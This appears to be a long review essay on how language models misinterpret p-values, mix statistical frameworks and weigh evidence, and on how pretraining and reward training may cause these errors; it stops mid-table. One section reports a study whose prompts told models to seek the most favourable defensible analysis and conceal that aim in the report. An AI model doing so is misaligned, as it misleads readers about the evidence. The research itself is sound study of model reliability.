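Frequentists have good reason to care about the stopping rule. A researcher who checks the data at five equally spaced points, and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, will report an effect in about 14% of trials where there is none. A model that reports p = 0.033 and adds that the stopping rule makes no difference has mixed frameworks, because that claim is true of a likelihood ratio but not of a p-value.

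### What early chatbots wrote

In early 2024, Rovetta and Mansournia asked ChatGPT 3.5 and Microsoft's Bing Copilot to explain p-values, confidence intervals and some related measures (*Are ChatGPT and Copilot Reliable for Health Education on Statistical Testing?*). They found that both chatbots mixed Fisher's statistical framework with Neyman and Pearson's. For example, ChatGPT wrote that a low p-value leads researchers to reject the null hypothesis (usually "no effect") and conclude "in favor of the alternative hypothesis, indicating evidence for a significant effect".

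The first half of that quotation describes Neyman and Pearson's procedure, a choice between two hypotheses at a preset error rate. The second half presents the decision as evidence, which is closer to Fisher's approach, although Fisher's p-value measures evidence against the tested hypothesis, not for another. The phrase "significant effect" may also lead readers to think the effect is important. An unmixed explanation would state in one sentence whether the result passed the preset cut-off and in another how poorly the data fit "no effect".

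Many textbooks teach the same blend, so a model trained on human writing could be expected to reproduce it. Some of Rovetta and Mansournia's other criticisms are too harsh. For example, Copilot wrote that larger samples lead to narrower confidence intervals. They call this false because a large sample from a highly variable population can have a wider interval than a small sample from a less variable one, but it is a good rule if the population stays the same. The evidence is also thin, since it consists of a few unscored answers from two chatbots.

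In an earlier conversation, ChatGPT mixed frequentist and Bayesian claims. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XX* (2023), the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers asked ChatGPT whether a p-value of 0.045 made his null hypothesis less plausible. ChatGPT replied that a lower p-value did make it less plausible, and then that a p-value doesn't directly measure plausibility. When he later specified a t-test with a sample of 100, ChatGPT predicted weak evidence against the null.

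That prediction is probably wrong for the default prior he had just mentioned, the unit information prior. This prior sets τ equal to σ, so r is 100, and for a one-sample test the formula gives a Bayes factor of about 1.4 in favour of the null. ChatGPT had correctly stated that the answer depends on the prior, but it still treated a p-value below 0.05 as evidence against the null when making its prediction. Wagenmakers, who favours Bayesian methods, asked leading questions throughout, so the conversation is an example of the error but can't show how common it was.

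### Just below and just above 0.05

A larger experiment tested threshold thinking, which treats results just below and just above a cut-off as different in kind. McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, tested 12 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in August and September 2024, and later added OpenAI's o3-mini. They asked three multiple-choice questions about invented studies:

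- **Description.** Cancer patients in group A lived 8.2 months on average and those in group B lived 7.5. Which group lived longer?
- **Prediction.** 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B. Is a new patient more likely to recover on drug A?
- **Decision.** Given the same drug results, which drug should doctors prescribe?

The researchers changed only the p-value, and asked each model every version of each question 100 times. The most revealing comparison was between 0.049 and 0.051. Rovetta and Mansournia recommend the S-value, −log₂(p), which converts a p-value into an equally surprising run of heads from a fair coin. It shows how small this difference is, since the two p-values correspond to 4.35 and 4.29 heads in a row. In the drug study, the percentages imply about 300 patients per group if p is 0.05. One more recovery on drug B would have raised the p-value to about 0.06,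 an increase five times as large as the gap between 0.049 and 0.051.

The models did worst on the prediction question. Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025) reports that they almost always chose drug A when the p-value was 0.049 and very seldom when it was 0.051. Exceptions included Claude 3 Haiku, which did well on the unmodified question. Results on the decision question varied more. Three of the five ChatGPT versions did well, while both versions of Gemini 1.5 changed their advice when the p-value crossed 0.05.

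The description question should have been the easiest, since 8.2 is greater than 7.5 whatever the p-value. Most models did reasonably well when each option began with a reminder that it concerned only the patients in the study, but considerably worse without the reminder. In 1,566 of roughly 3,000 trials without it, counting every p-value and prompt, Claude 3 Sonnet answered that the averages were no different. Some models may have thought the question was about patients in general, which would make their caution more reasonable, but "no different" would still be wrong.

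Newer models weren't consistently better. The reasoning model o3-mini switched at 0.05 on both drug questions, and on the description question it did worse than every ChatGPT version except 3.5 Turbo. Some models' answers also mentioned significance when there was no p-value. One such answer, from GPT-4o, included the objection that the study didn't report whether the difference was statistically significant.

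McShane and colleagues also added guidance from the American Statistical Association to the prompts. One prompt contained all six principles from its 2016 statement on p-values, and another contained only the principle that conclusions shouldn't depend solely on whether a p-value passes a threshold. Neither reduced threshold thinking, and both arguably made it worse. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, began switching at 0.05 on the prediction question when given either version. The researchers suggest that the guidance may have drawn the models' attention to p-values and thresholds, but they didn't test this.

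### Would Neyman and Pearson mark these answers wrong?

The answer keys for the two drug questions rely partly on a Bayesian argument. With a flat prior, the probability that drug A is better is 1 − p/2, so it falls only from 0.9755 to 0.9745 as the p-value rises from 0.049 to 0.051. That difference of a tenth of a percentage point shouldn't change a sensible prediction.

A defender of Neyman and Pearson could object that a cut-off is supposed to work this way. Someone who has fixed α at 0.05 has to treat p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 differently, because changing the cut-off after seeing the result would break the guarantee about error rates. On this view, "It cannot be determined" is a reasonable answer when p is 0.051.

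This defence is weaker for the decision question. Neither drug was the established treatment, and nothing in the question made one wrong choice worse than the other. A rule that treats the two errors alike would choose the drug with more recoveries, whatever the p-value. Failing to reject the hypothesis of no difference also doesn't justify telling doctors that the drugs are equally effective. The questions gave no α or power, so a model that used 0.05 supplied that cut-off itself.

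The answer keys don't require a flat prior. Any prior that treats the drugs alike makes A the better bet for a new patient, because more patients recovered on it. But saying A is the better bet is a weaker claim than saying it is more effective. A cautious reader might put substantial probability on no difference and answer "It cannot be determined" at both 0.049 and 0.051. Both answers would be wrong under the key, even though the reader didn't treat 0.05 as a threshold. The jump in answers between the two p-values is therefore better evidence of threshold thinking than the number of wrong answers.

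GPT-4o's explanations suggest that it wasn't following Neyman and Pearson consistently. At p = 0.049 it described the result as "providing evidence against the null hypothesis", and at p = 0.051 it wrote that there was not enough evidence to reject it. It was mixing frameworks by using a cut-off designed for decisions to grade the strength of evidence. All the models in the experiment date from early 2025 or before, so the results can't establish how current ones behave.

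### Rejecting a false statement and explaining why

In newer tests, models must identify common misreadings of statistics, a task people find hard. McShane and colleagues cite a study in which psychologists and students judged six false statements about a p-value of 0.01. Only six of the 30 participants who taught statistics rejected all of them, and none of the 44 students did.

Models can do much better, at least at judging whether a statement is true. *Better ask ChatGPT?!* (Weise, Stenzhorn and Wagenpfeil, 2025) tested GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 3.1 on 26 misinterpretations. On average, the models rejected 73% when the prompt asked only whether a statement was true or false, and 97% when it placed the statement in the context of significance testing. The test included no true statements, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The smaller Llama rejected all 26 with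 the second prompt, but only 81% of its explanations were fully correct.

*Classifying 25 Misinterpretations of Statistical Tests* (2026) found a similar gap in six model configurations. The models rejected most of the false statements. When they received the statements one at a time instead of all 25 together, they made far fewer errors, and some made none. But even when they correctly rejected a statement, their explanations often introduced new fallacies, which scoring only the verdicts would have missed. The most frequent fallacies included mixing inferential logics, using thresholds ritually, and reading intervals overconfidently.

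Choosing the right test and calculating its result are separate skills. *Can Large Language Models Replace Statistical Software?* (Staudt, 2026) tested seven models on a survey of 134 children to see whether riding a kick scooter was associated with knee pain. All seven chose the right test. GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also reconstructed the data correctly and reported p = 0.07. The reference answer was 0.12, because the statistical software applied a correction for small samples that the models left out. Staudt counts this as a failure to match the software, but the uncorrected test is also a standard choice, and neither p-value is below 0.05.

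Staudt's marking scheme itself mixes the hypothesis with the test result. It states the alternative hypothesis as a "statistically significant relationship" between the two variables, but the alternative should be that a relationship exists in the population. Statistical significance is a property of the sample result, so it can't be part of the hypothesis being tested. Every model received the top grade for its hypotheses, but we can't tell from the grades whether any of them made this mistake.

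General statistics exams don't settle whether models mix statistical frameworks either. In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) gave 73 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, which scored between 55% and 78%. Several questions depended on results from earlier questions that the models never received, so some of the lost marks had little to do with statistical understanding. The overall scores also don't separate mixed frameworks from other errors.

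No large study appears to have counted how often models mix frequentist and Bayesian claims in free text. The test of 25 misinterpretations comes closest, but all its statements are about frequentist methods. A direct study could give models a p-value in some cases, a posterior probability in others and both in the rest, ask for a written summary, and have statisticians mark each sentence that claims more than the given numbers support. Whether a model's own probabilities obey Bayes' rule is a separate question, because a model could update its beliefs correctly and still describe a p-value as the probability that a hypothesis is true.

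### One dataset, many analyses

Models that analyse data also have to choose a method, and someone who wants a particular result can influence that choice. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had four models from the Claude and Qwen families test one hypothesis on each of three datasets. The datasets covered skin tone and red cards in football, television news and political views, and the effect of AI assistance on programmers' speed. Each analyst had to estimate the same quantity, but decided for itself how to clean the data, which statistical model to use and how to calculate uncertainty.

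The researchers also varied the framing. Some prompts were neutral, and others described the hypothesis as true or as probably false. Two more told the model to look for the most favourable analysis it could defend, and the stronger of these also told it not to mention this in the report. An AI auditor passed 3,303 of the 4,946 analyses.

Even with the same data and hypothesis, the analyses often reached opposite conclusions. Depending on the dataset, the share that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the strongest instruction to find support than under the sceptical prompt. Merely describing the hypothesis as true or false had a modest effect. The auditor rejected more than half the analyses from the two prompts that asked for favourable results and about a fifth of the others, which reduced the difference in support between prompts but did not eliminate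 it.

The prompts that asked for support also encouraged the models to adjust the statistical framework. They told the models to use one-sided tests, which turn a two-sided p-value of 0.08 into 0.04 if the effect is in the predicted direction, and suggested Bayesian methods with "directional priors aligned with the hypothesis". If a model tries both frameworks and keeps the more favourable answer, the results of either are hard to interpret. The p-value assumes that the analyst would have run the same test on different data, and a prior chosen for the result it gives does not represent what anyone believed before seeing the data.

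Bertran and colleagues didn't count how many analyses mixed frameworks, and they required every analyst to report a p-value and a confidence interval. Their experiment is therefore better evidence that framing changes which method a model chooses than that framing causes a model to mix frameworks.

Analyses can also differ when nobody is pushing for a particular result. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) ran six models repeatedly on the same records of public appointments in Canada. Even with identical settings, the estimated slopes differed in size and sometimes in sign, largely because the models prepared the data differently. But most slopes were small relative to their standard errors, so most analyses agreed that there was no clear relationship. Counting positive and negative slopes as opposite findings would exaggerate the disagreement.

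A written report may leave out the analyst's statistical choices. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) presents a tool for finding what it calls silent decisions, which appear in an analyst's code but not in its prose. If a language model fits a Bayesian model in its code but writes only that the effect was "significant", a reader can't tell what "significant" means.

### Using both frameworks openly

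Using more than one statistical framework is legitimate if the writer labels each result and interprets it according to the framework that produced it. Many statisticians mix frameworks deliberately. For example, designers of Bayesian trials often run simulations to estimate how frequently a useless treatment would be approved, which is a frequentist property of a Bayesian method.

For the trial of 100 people, a mixed report might read:

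> "The result was significant (p = 0.046), so there is a 95% chance that the capsule works."

A report that keeps the frameworks apart might read:

> "Pain scores averaged 4 points lower on the capsule. If the capsule had no effect, about 5% of such trials would show a difference at least this large in either direction (p = 0.046). In a separate Bayesian analysis, we assumed beforehand that benefit and harm were equally likely and that effects of more than a few points were improbable. Under those assumptions, the probability that the capsule reduces pain is 92%."

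The two percentages in the second report measure different things, and a reader who disagrees with the prior can discount the 92% without discarding the p-value. The mixed report states no prior, so readers can't do the same with its 95%. The Bayesian calculation that comes closest to justifying that figure uses a flat prior, and it gives a probability of benefit of about 98%.

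## How training could produce these patterns

A model's errors in weighing evidence could come from the text it learned to predict, from the preferences of the people who rated its answers, or from the problems it practised on. Errors that come from the text should be present before any post-training, while errors that come from raters should appear or grow when developers train the model on raters' choices. The surest way to establish a cause is to change only one part of training, but most of the evidence so far is less direct.

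### Textbooks that already mix the frameworks

Bayesian journals, psychology papers and supplement advertisements follow different standards of evidence, and a model in pretraining predicts each kind of text best by matching its standard. If 60% of passages like the current one continue with a misreading of the p-value, the model predicts best by giving that misreading a probability of 60%, even though it is wrong.

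Misreadings are common partly because of how textbooks presented statistics. Fisher and Neyman argued for decades, but from the 1940s onwards many psychology textbooks taught significance testing as a single method and didn't mention the dispute. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who wrote about this history in *Mindless Statistics* (2004), calls the result a hybrid. It combined Fisher's single null hypothesis and his use of the p-value as a measure of evidence with Neyman and Pearson's fixed cut-off and language of rejection. It usually left out the specific alternative hypothesis and the power calculation that Neyman and Pearson used. Readers also wanted to know how probable the hypothesis was. Neither method calculates this, but some authors implied that the p-value gave the answer.

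Researchers who learned from these books make the same mistakes. In *Statistical Inference*, Oakes (1986) gave 70 academic psychologists six false statements about a significant result, and only two of the psychologists rejected all six. Most statistics teachers in a later study that McShane and colleagues cite also made such mistakes. The textbooks haven't improved much. In *Failing Grade*, Cassidy and colleagues (2019) examined 30 introductory psychology textbooks and found that 89% of those that explained statistical significance did so incorrectly.

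If models copy this writing, they should mix frameworks before post-training, and do so more often when a prompt resembles the texts that contain the error. There is some evidence that models' responses depend on training text and context in this way. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that written expressions of uncertainty vary between domains, and suggests that a model's wording will therefore depend on its training data and the context as well as its uncertainty. The models that Weise and colleagues tested also rejected more misinterpretations when the prompt mentioned significance testing. Mentioning it may have made the question resemble the many articles that correct these errors, or it may just have made the question clearer.

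This evidence is only suggestive, and a direct test would require training the same model with and without the faulty explanations. Copying also can't be the whole explanation. Models now reject these misreadings more reliably than the statistics teachers did, so they must have learned from the corrections too.

### When style is a good guide to quality

A report that describes its sample and adjustments is usually more reliable than one that doesn't. A model that learns this from text could come to treat technical vocabulary and style as signs of reliability, even when the content is unsound.

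Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested part of this mechanism in *Formality is Favored*. They invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of each, so that a newspaper-style text might give one birth date and a social media post another. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2 on these biographies and checked which fact it assigned a higher probability. The model favored facts in newspaper style over those in social media style 60.7% of the time, and over those in the style of a novel 63.9% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Scientific reports did about as well as newspapers. In Pythia, another family of models, the preference for newspaper style grew with model size.

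The researchers then tried to create a preference. They attributed conflicting facts to two groups of invented newspapers, and added neutral texts that supported one group more often than the other. The model came to favour the more often supported newspapers, even on facts about other people that had no supporting text. When the support was equal, it had almost no preference. This is causal evidence that a model can learn which sources tend to agree with the rest of its training text, and then favour those sources on new claims. But the experiment concerns which facts a small model absorbs during training, and weighing two sources in a prompt may work differently.

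Learning to predict text gives a model much less practice in checking numbers. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) found that models gave a source with impossible statistics nearly as much weight as one with valid statistics, though they could often find the flaw when they reviewed the claim by itself. One fabricated 95% interval ran from 74.97% to 75.03% for a sample of 2,400 customers, but an interval that narrow would need about eight million customers. Pradhan and Goley suggest that models don't learn to notice such flaws because published statistics are almost always internally consistent.

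*The Prevalence of Statistical Reporting Errors in Psychology* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2016) found that half of the papers it checked contained at least one p-value that didn't match its own test statistic. Authors who misreport a number usually don't know it, so they write the rest of the paper as if the number were right. Noticing the error therefore doesn't help a model predict the rest of the paper. It helps only when the text discusses the mistake, as a correction or a critical review would.

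### One model at four stages

Pradhan and Goley also tested OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, at four points in its post-training. The first version had learned from example answers. The second had also been trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better. The last two had gone through successive rounds of reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards.

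Each model read a workplace discussion in which one source's estimate disagreed with three others. The model scored 0 if its estimate matched the average of the three and 1 if it matched the dissenter's. The table shows how much the score changed with the dissenter's message.

| Stage | Sound method instead of a bare claim | Sound method instead of an unsuitable one | Valid statistics instead of impossible ones |
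|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Preference pairs | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Checked rewards, first round | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Checked rewards, second round | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.06 |

By the end of training, OLMo had become better at telling a suitable method from technical language that didn't fit the task, but it still barely distinguished valid statistics from impossible ones. Its ability to judge methods fell after the preference stage and then rose, although Pradhan and Goley say it improved "monotonically". The influence of a sound method also fell at that stage, from 0.61 to 0.50, so preference training does not seem to have taught this model to trust technical descriptions.

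The response to impossible statistics did increase slightly, from 0.02 to 0.06. Its 95% interval included zero at the first two stages and excluded zero at the last two. The increase is too small to be of much practical use, but it counts against the idea that checked rewards made the problem worse.

The comparison can't show that the problem began in pretraining, because the researchers didn't test the base model, the version before post-training. Either pretraining or the example answers could have taught OLMo to accept impossible numbers. Each stage also built on the one before, so checked rewards might have had a different effect without the preference stage. Pradhan and Goley acknowledge that they did not directly test whether models learn this trust in analytical style from patterns in text.

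### Do raters reward balance?

In preference training, developers often build a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, and then train the language model to write answers that score well. When raters disagree about an issue, a one-sided answer pleases some and annoys others, while a balanced answer may not annoy anyone much. A model could learn from such ratings to give balanced answers, and then give them even when the evidence strongly favors one side.

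*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* shows that people like balance on political questions. The researchers chose 20 issues that depend largely on values, such as abortion and gun control, and adapted ten prompts on each issue from Reddit posts. Every prompt received eight answers. Five were the ordinary answers of different models. The researchers had GPT-5.4 write the other three, of which two argued for opposite sides and the third gave each side a short paragraph and added a sentence about the trade-offs. 7,434 Americans stated their own positions and rated four answers each, without knowing which model had written them.

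To find the most neutral answer on each issue, the researchers first removed any answer if another had higher approval from one side and at least equal approval from the other. From the rest, they chose the one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. The balanced answer won on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other type won on more than three.

This measure favours equal approval by design, so the approval scores themselves, which range from 0 to 1, are more informative about training. The last column assumes the same number of raters on each side.

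| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6's ordinary answer | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.685 |

Each side rated answers that agreed with it above balanced ones, so a reward model trained on one side's ratings would favour one-sided answers. If developers pooled both sides' ratings, the balanced answer would score highest, but only 0.015 above Claude's ordinary answer. Training could pick up this preference for agreement, but the researchers didn't train a model on these ratings, so the study doesn't show that this has happened.

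It also doesn't show that people want balance on questions of fact. A rater can respect an opponent's values on carbon taxes and still dislike an answer that gives space to a refuted claim. For this reason, the researchers chose questions like "do you favor carbon taxes?" over "is climate change occurring?". They expect raters to object to misleading arguments on factual questions, which would push answers towards the truth, but they leave this to future work.

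Their expectation may be too optimistic where many people believe something false. Equal approval gives both sides equal weight even if one is much smaller. The researchers also suggest that an answer should include a position when enough people hold it, whether or not it is plausible in the abstract. That rule is reasonable for questions of value, but on questions of fact it would require answers to include any myth that enough people believe.

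### Hedging, vagueness and jargon

Evidence on plain expressions of doubt suggests that raters don't also encourage false balance by rewarding caution. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers and left others direct. A good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, a hedged correct answer second, a hedged wrong answer third and a direct wrong answer last. All five preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

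An earlier paper, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), found the same dislike of doubt in human raters, who were biased against language that weakened a claim but had no matching preference for language that strengthened it. A reward model also showed no preference for strengthened statements, giving them an average score of 0.82, compared with 4.03 for plain ones. Models that had gone through preference training used more strengtheners than weakeners, while base models and models trained only on instructions did the reverse. This difference would be expected if preference training discourages doubt.

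However, a model can avoid commitment without admitting doubt. "Some researchers report benefits, while others raise questions" contains no first-person hedge but makes almost no definite claim. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found that reward models favour a related kind of vagueness, in which an answer makes many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then compared four reward models' choices with the majority vote of three people. For both vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with the majority more than half the time. Because each rewrite changed mainly one feature, the experiment is fairly good evidence of how these features affect reward models' scores, but it doesn't show what a language model would learn from those scores.

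Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the origin of these preferences in data used to train the reward models. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. Training can amplify this slight preference. In the usual formula, the probability that people choose one answer over another depends on the difference between the answers' scores, and a 54.4% preference corresponds to a difference of ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18. The language model then learns to raise its score, subject to a penalty of strength β for departing from its earlier behaviour. The best trade-off multiplies the odds of using jargon by exp(0.18/β). If β is 0.05 and the model originally used jargon in half its answers, it would end up using it in about 97% of them. This example illustrates amplification but doesn't estimate its usual size, because it assumes that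 the answers are otherwise equally good and that training finds the best trade-off.

### Citations as a sign of quality

Citations might work the same way as jargon, because they are easier for raters to count than to check. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected more than 12,000 votes from people comparing answers by models that search the web. Answers with more citations tended to win. In about 800 conversations, the researchers also used a language model to check whether each cited page supported its claim. In a statistical model of which answers won, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, which means that a one-unit difference in the standardised number of citations multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.33 and 1.31 respectively.

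Experts seem harder to impress with citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons that 102 researchers made between answers to scientific questions. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8 points. In a second, much smaller dataset, experts penalised answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists. Four language models acting as judges responded more strongly to variety in the larger dataset, by 5.2 to 7.5 points, although they couldn't open the sources. This matters because developers often use models in place of human raters.

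Both citation studies are correlational, so raters may be responding to something else about answers with more citations, such as their thoroughness. Neither study measured whether raters reward an answer for giving a large trial more weight than a small one. A direct test would show people two answers that cite the same trial and testimonials but draw different conclusions from them.

### Practice problems with sound premises

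When training rewards answers that can be checked automatically, such as answers to mathematics questions, nearly all the problems can be solved as stated. A model that questions a number in the problem therefore gains nothing and may lose the reward.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) examines how this training affects models' responses to mathematics problems made unanswerable by missing or ambiguous information. Standard training could cut the refusal rate on these problems by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable largely reversed the drop, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The improvement also extended to factual questions. Because the researchers changed the training itself, these results are strong evidence that it caused the changes in refusal.

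Bayes' rule helps explain why a few flawed problems could have a large effect. If every training problem is sound, the prior odds of a flaw are zero, and no warning sign can raise them. If 10% are flawed, the prior odds are 1 to 9. A warning sign that is 30 times as common in flawed problems raises the odds to 30 to 9, a 77% probability of a flaw, and declining to answer becomes the better choice. The rewards favour behaviour that follows this rule, even though the model doesn't calculate it explicitly.

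A model can't solve a problem that lacks necessary information, but it can still produce an estimate from a study that reports an impossible confidence interval. This difference may explain why OLMo's response to impossible statistics stayed almost flat through two rounds of training with checked rewards instead of getting worse.

Rewarding answers that a program can check could also fail to stop models from mixing statistical frameworks. If the program checks only that a model calculated p = 0.046, the model receives the full reward even if it then says that the treatment has a 95.4% chance of working. This would fit the finding that models often judge a statement about p-values correctly but explain it badly, though nobody seems to have tested the connection.

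### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers could test these explanations by post-training several copies of one base model. All the copies would first learn from the same example answers, so that they could respond to questions. One would then get no further training, one would get preference training, one would get training with checked rewards, and one would get both. Running each version several times would show how much the results vary by chance. The researchers would also test the base model, with a few worked examples in the prompt to show it the task.

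| Proposed cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Text that mixes statistical frameworks | The base model already misreads p-values, especially after prompts that resemble faulty textbooks |
| Style that usually accompanies sound work | The base model already gives impossible and valid statistics similar weight |
| Raters who prefer agreeable answers | False balance on factual questions grows only in the copies with preference training |
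| Practice problems with sound premises | Copies with checked rewards question impossible numbers less often |

Researchers could train more copies of the model to test whether the content of each training signal matters. One copy could learn from the choices of raters who had read the studies and picked the answer that weighed them better. Another could practise on problems, 10% of which contain impossible figures. If the first copy gave less false balance and the second questioned impossible figures more often, the fault would lie in what developers reward, not in preference training or checked rewards themselves.

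The example answers need the same scrutiny, because other language models often write them. A copy trained on these answers could pick up patterns from a model that had extensive preference training, even if the copy had none. One set of examples should therefore come from people who know how to weigh evidence.

To distinguish the two explanations that concern pretraining, researchers would have to change the pretraining text, not just the post-training. They could, for instance, continue pretraining copies of a base model on papers with impossible statistics and give only some of the copies the corrections. Li and colleagues used invented newspapers to show that this kind of manipulation works on a small scale. The Allen Institute publishes OLMo 3's base model and training data, so other researchers could try this experiment without pretraining a model from scratch.

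## Measuring the weight a model gives to evidence

If a researcher asks a model how likely a claim is, adds one piece of evidence and asks again, the two answers show how much weight the model gave that evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, so dividing the later odds by the earlier ones recovers the ratio the model used:

Implied likelihood ratio = stated odds after the evidence ÷ stated odds before it

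Suppose a model gives the herbal capsule a 20% chance of working and raises this to 50% after reading about a positive trial. The odds go from 0.25 to 1, so the implied likelihood ratio is 4. In a separate conversation, the model again starts at 20% and moves to 50%, this time after reading one testimonial from the manufacturer's website, so the implied ratio is again 4. But a positive trial with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate has a ratio of 16 and should have raised the probability to 80%. The testimonial has a ratio of about 1 and should have left the probability at about 20%.

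This model gives strong and weak evidence equal influence. On a log scale, where the weights of independent evidence add up, the model gave the trial half the weight it should have, because ln 4 is half of ln 16. The ratio is a better measure than percentage points because the same ratio changes the probability by different amounts depending on where it starts. A ratio of 4 raises 20% to 50% but raises 90% only to 97%.

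Judging an implied ratio requires a correct one to compare it with. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) calculates the expected ratio from the model's own probabilities, dividing the probability it assigns to the evidence's wording under one hypothesis by the probability it assigns under another. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation, across many examples, between the logarithm of this ratio and the actual change in the model's log odds. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports that the coefficient correlated strongly with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.906) in five families of models without instruction tuning.

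A correlation is unaffected by scale, so a model that made every change half as large as it should would still have a perfect coefficient. A model can also be consistent with its own likelihoods even when those likelihoods are wrong, for example if it assumes that glowing testimonials rarely appear unless a product works.

Asking a model directly for a likelihood ratio doesn't seem to work well. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), requests for a log likelihood ratio produced inflated weights that often had the wrong sign, so evidence for a hypothesis counted against it. When the correct ratio can't be calculated, researchers can still test whether evidence shifts a model's judgment in the right direction. *Hearsay or Fact?* does this with pairs of sentences, one that strengthens a hypothesis and one that weakens it.

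### Checks that don't need a correct ratio

Changes in log odds should add when pieces of evidence are independent given whether the claim is true. But a model can pass this test with the wrong weights. Suppose the correct likelihood ratios are 16 for a trial and 1 for a testimonial. A model that gives each a ratio of 4, and raises 20% to 80% after seeing both, passes the test and reaches the right answer because both pairs of ratios multiply to 16. Researchers therefore need to test each piece of evidence separately as well as in combination.

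The implied ratio also shouldn't depend on the starting probability. Kawada and Kellis found that it does when models receive a proposed answer to an arithmetic problem. They describe the result with a formula:

Log odds after = w × log odds before + contribution of the evidence

For a Bayesian, w is 1. In nine models it was between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave too little weight to the answers they had favoured before seeing the evidence. The example below shows how claims about the capsule would be affected if w were 0.5 and the evidence contributed ln 2.

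| Before | After | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 4 |
| 50% | 67% | 2 |
| 80% | 80% | 1 |

The evidence is the same in every row. A researcher who tested only the first row would conclude that the model gave the evidence a lot of weight, when part of the change came from neglecting the prior. Testing several priors, for instance by supplying different base rates in the prompt, would separate the weight given to the evidence from neglect of the prior.

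A value of w below 1 also makes order matter, because each new message reduces the influence of everything before it. Suppose a model starts at 50% and reads one study with a ratio of 16 and another with a ratio of 1/4. The correct answer is 80% in either order. With w at 0.5, the model ends at 50% if the favourable study comes first and 89% if it comes last. Kawada and Kellis report order effects of the kind the formula predicts. They also report that a second agreeing message adds less than the first.

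An exact copy of a report should not change the odds that a claim is true. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested this with false news claims. Phi4 accepted 21% of them after one report and 90% after three copies attributed to three outlets. Llama 3.2's acceptance rate rose from 6% to 71%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 64% to 76%. With a note that the copies came from one source, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims, including true ones. It overcorrected, since three copies should have the same effect as one report. Scoring only the drop in acceptance would have counted this error as a success.

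Shao and colleagues tested how models weigh reports that share a source but aren't copies of each other. Each report was right 65% of the time, and the correlation between errors within a source varied. At correlations of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1, three agreeing reports from one source should count as 3, 1.70, 1.27 and 1 independent reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched the two middle values almost exactly. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the reports weights of 3.9, 2.6, 2.2 and 2.9. When the three reports were fully dependent, it therefore counted them as nearly three independent ones, which is enough to raise a 50% probability to 86% instead of 65%. GPT-6 Luna gave three reports less weight than a single report should get, 0.67 at a correlation of 0.3 and 0.78 at 0.6.

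Opus and Sol could reason before answering, while Haiku and Luna had reasoning turned off, which may explain much of the difference. The prompts also stated every probability the models needed, so success here shows that a model can calculate with a known correlation, but not that it can estimate how closely two newspaper reports are related.

Another check is to ask a model, before a result is known, what probability it would assign after each possible result. The average of those probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, should equal the model's current probability. With a 20% prior, the capsule trial has a 20% chance of a positive result, which would raise the probability to 80%, and an 80% chance of a null result, which would lower it to 5%. The weighted average is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%, which matches the prior. If a model would move only to 50% after a positive result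 and to 5% after a null one, the average is 14%, so its answers are inconsistent. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) calls a version of this rule, the martingale property, a necessary condition for Bayesian learning and cites experiments in which language models violated it.

### Testing models against known posteriors

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether models' probabilities were consistent and, where the correct answer is known, accurate. They began with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that individually look fair according to someone's stated probabilities but together guarantee that person a loss. Nobody can make a Dutch book against a person whose probabilities obey the basic rules of probability.

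The researchers used questions about future events to write ten scenarios for each of three rules. These are some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in separate conversations.

| Rule | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
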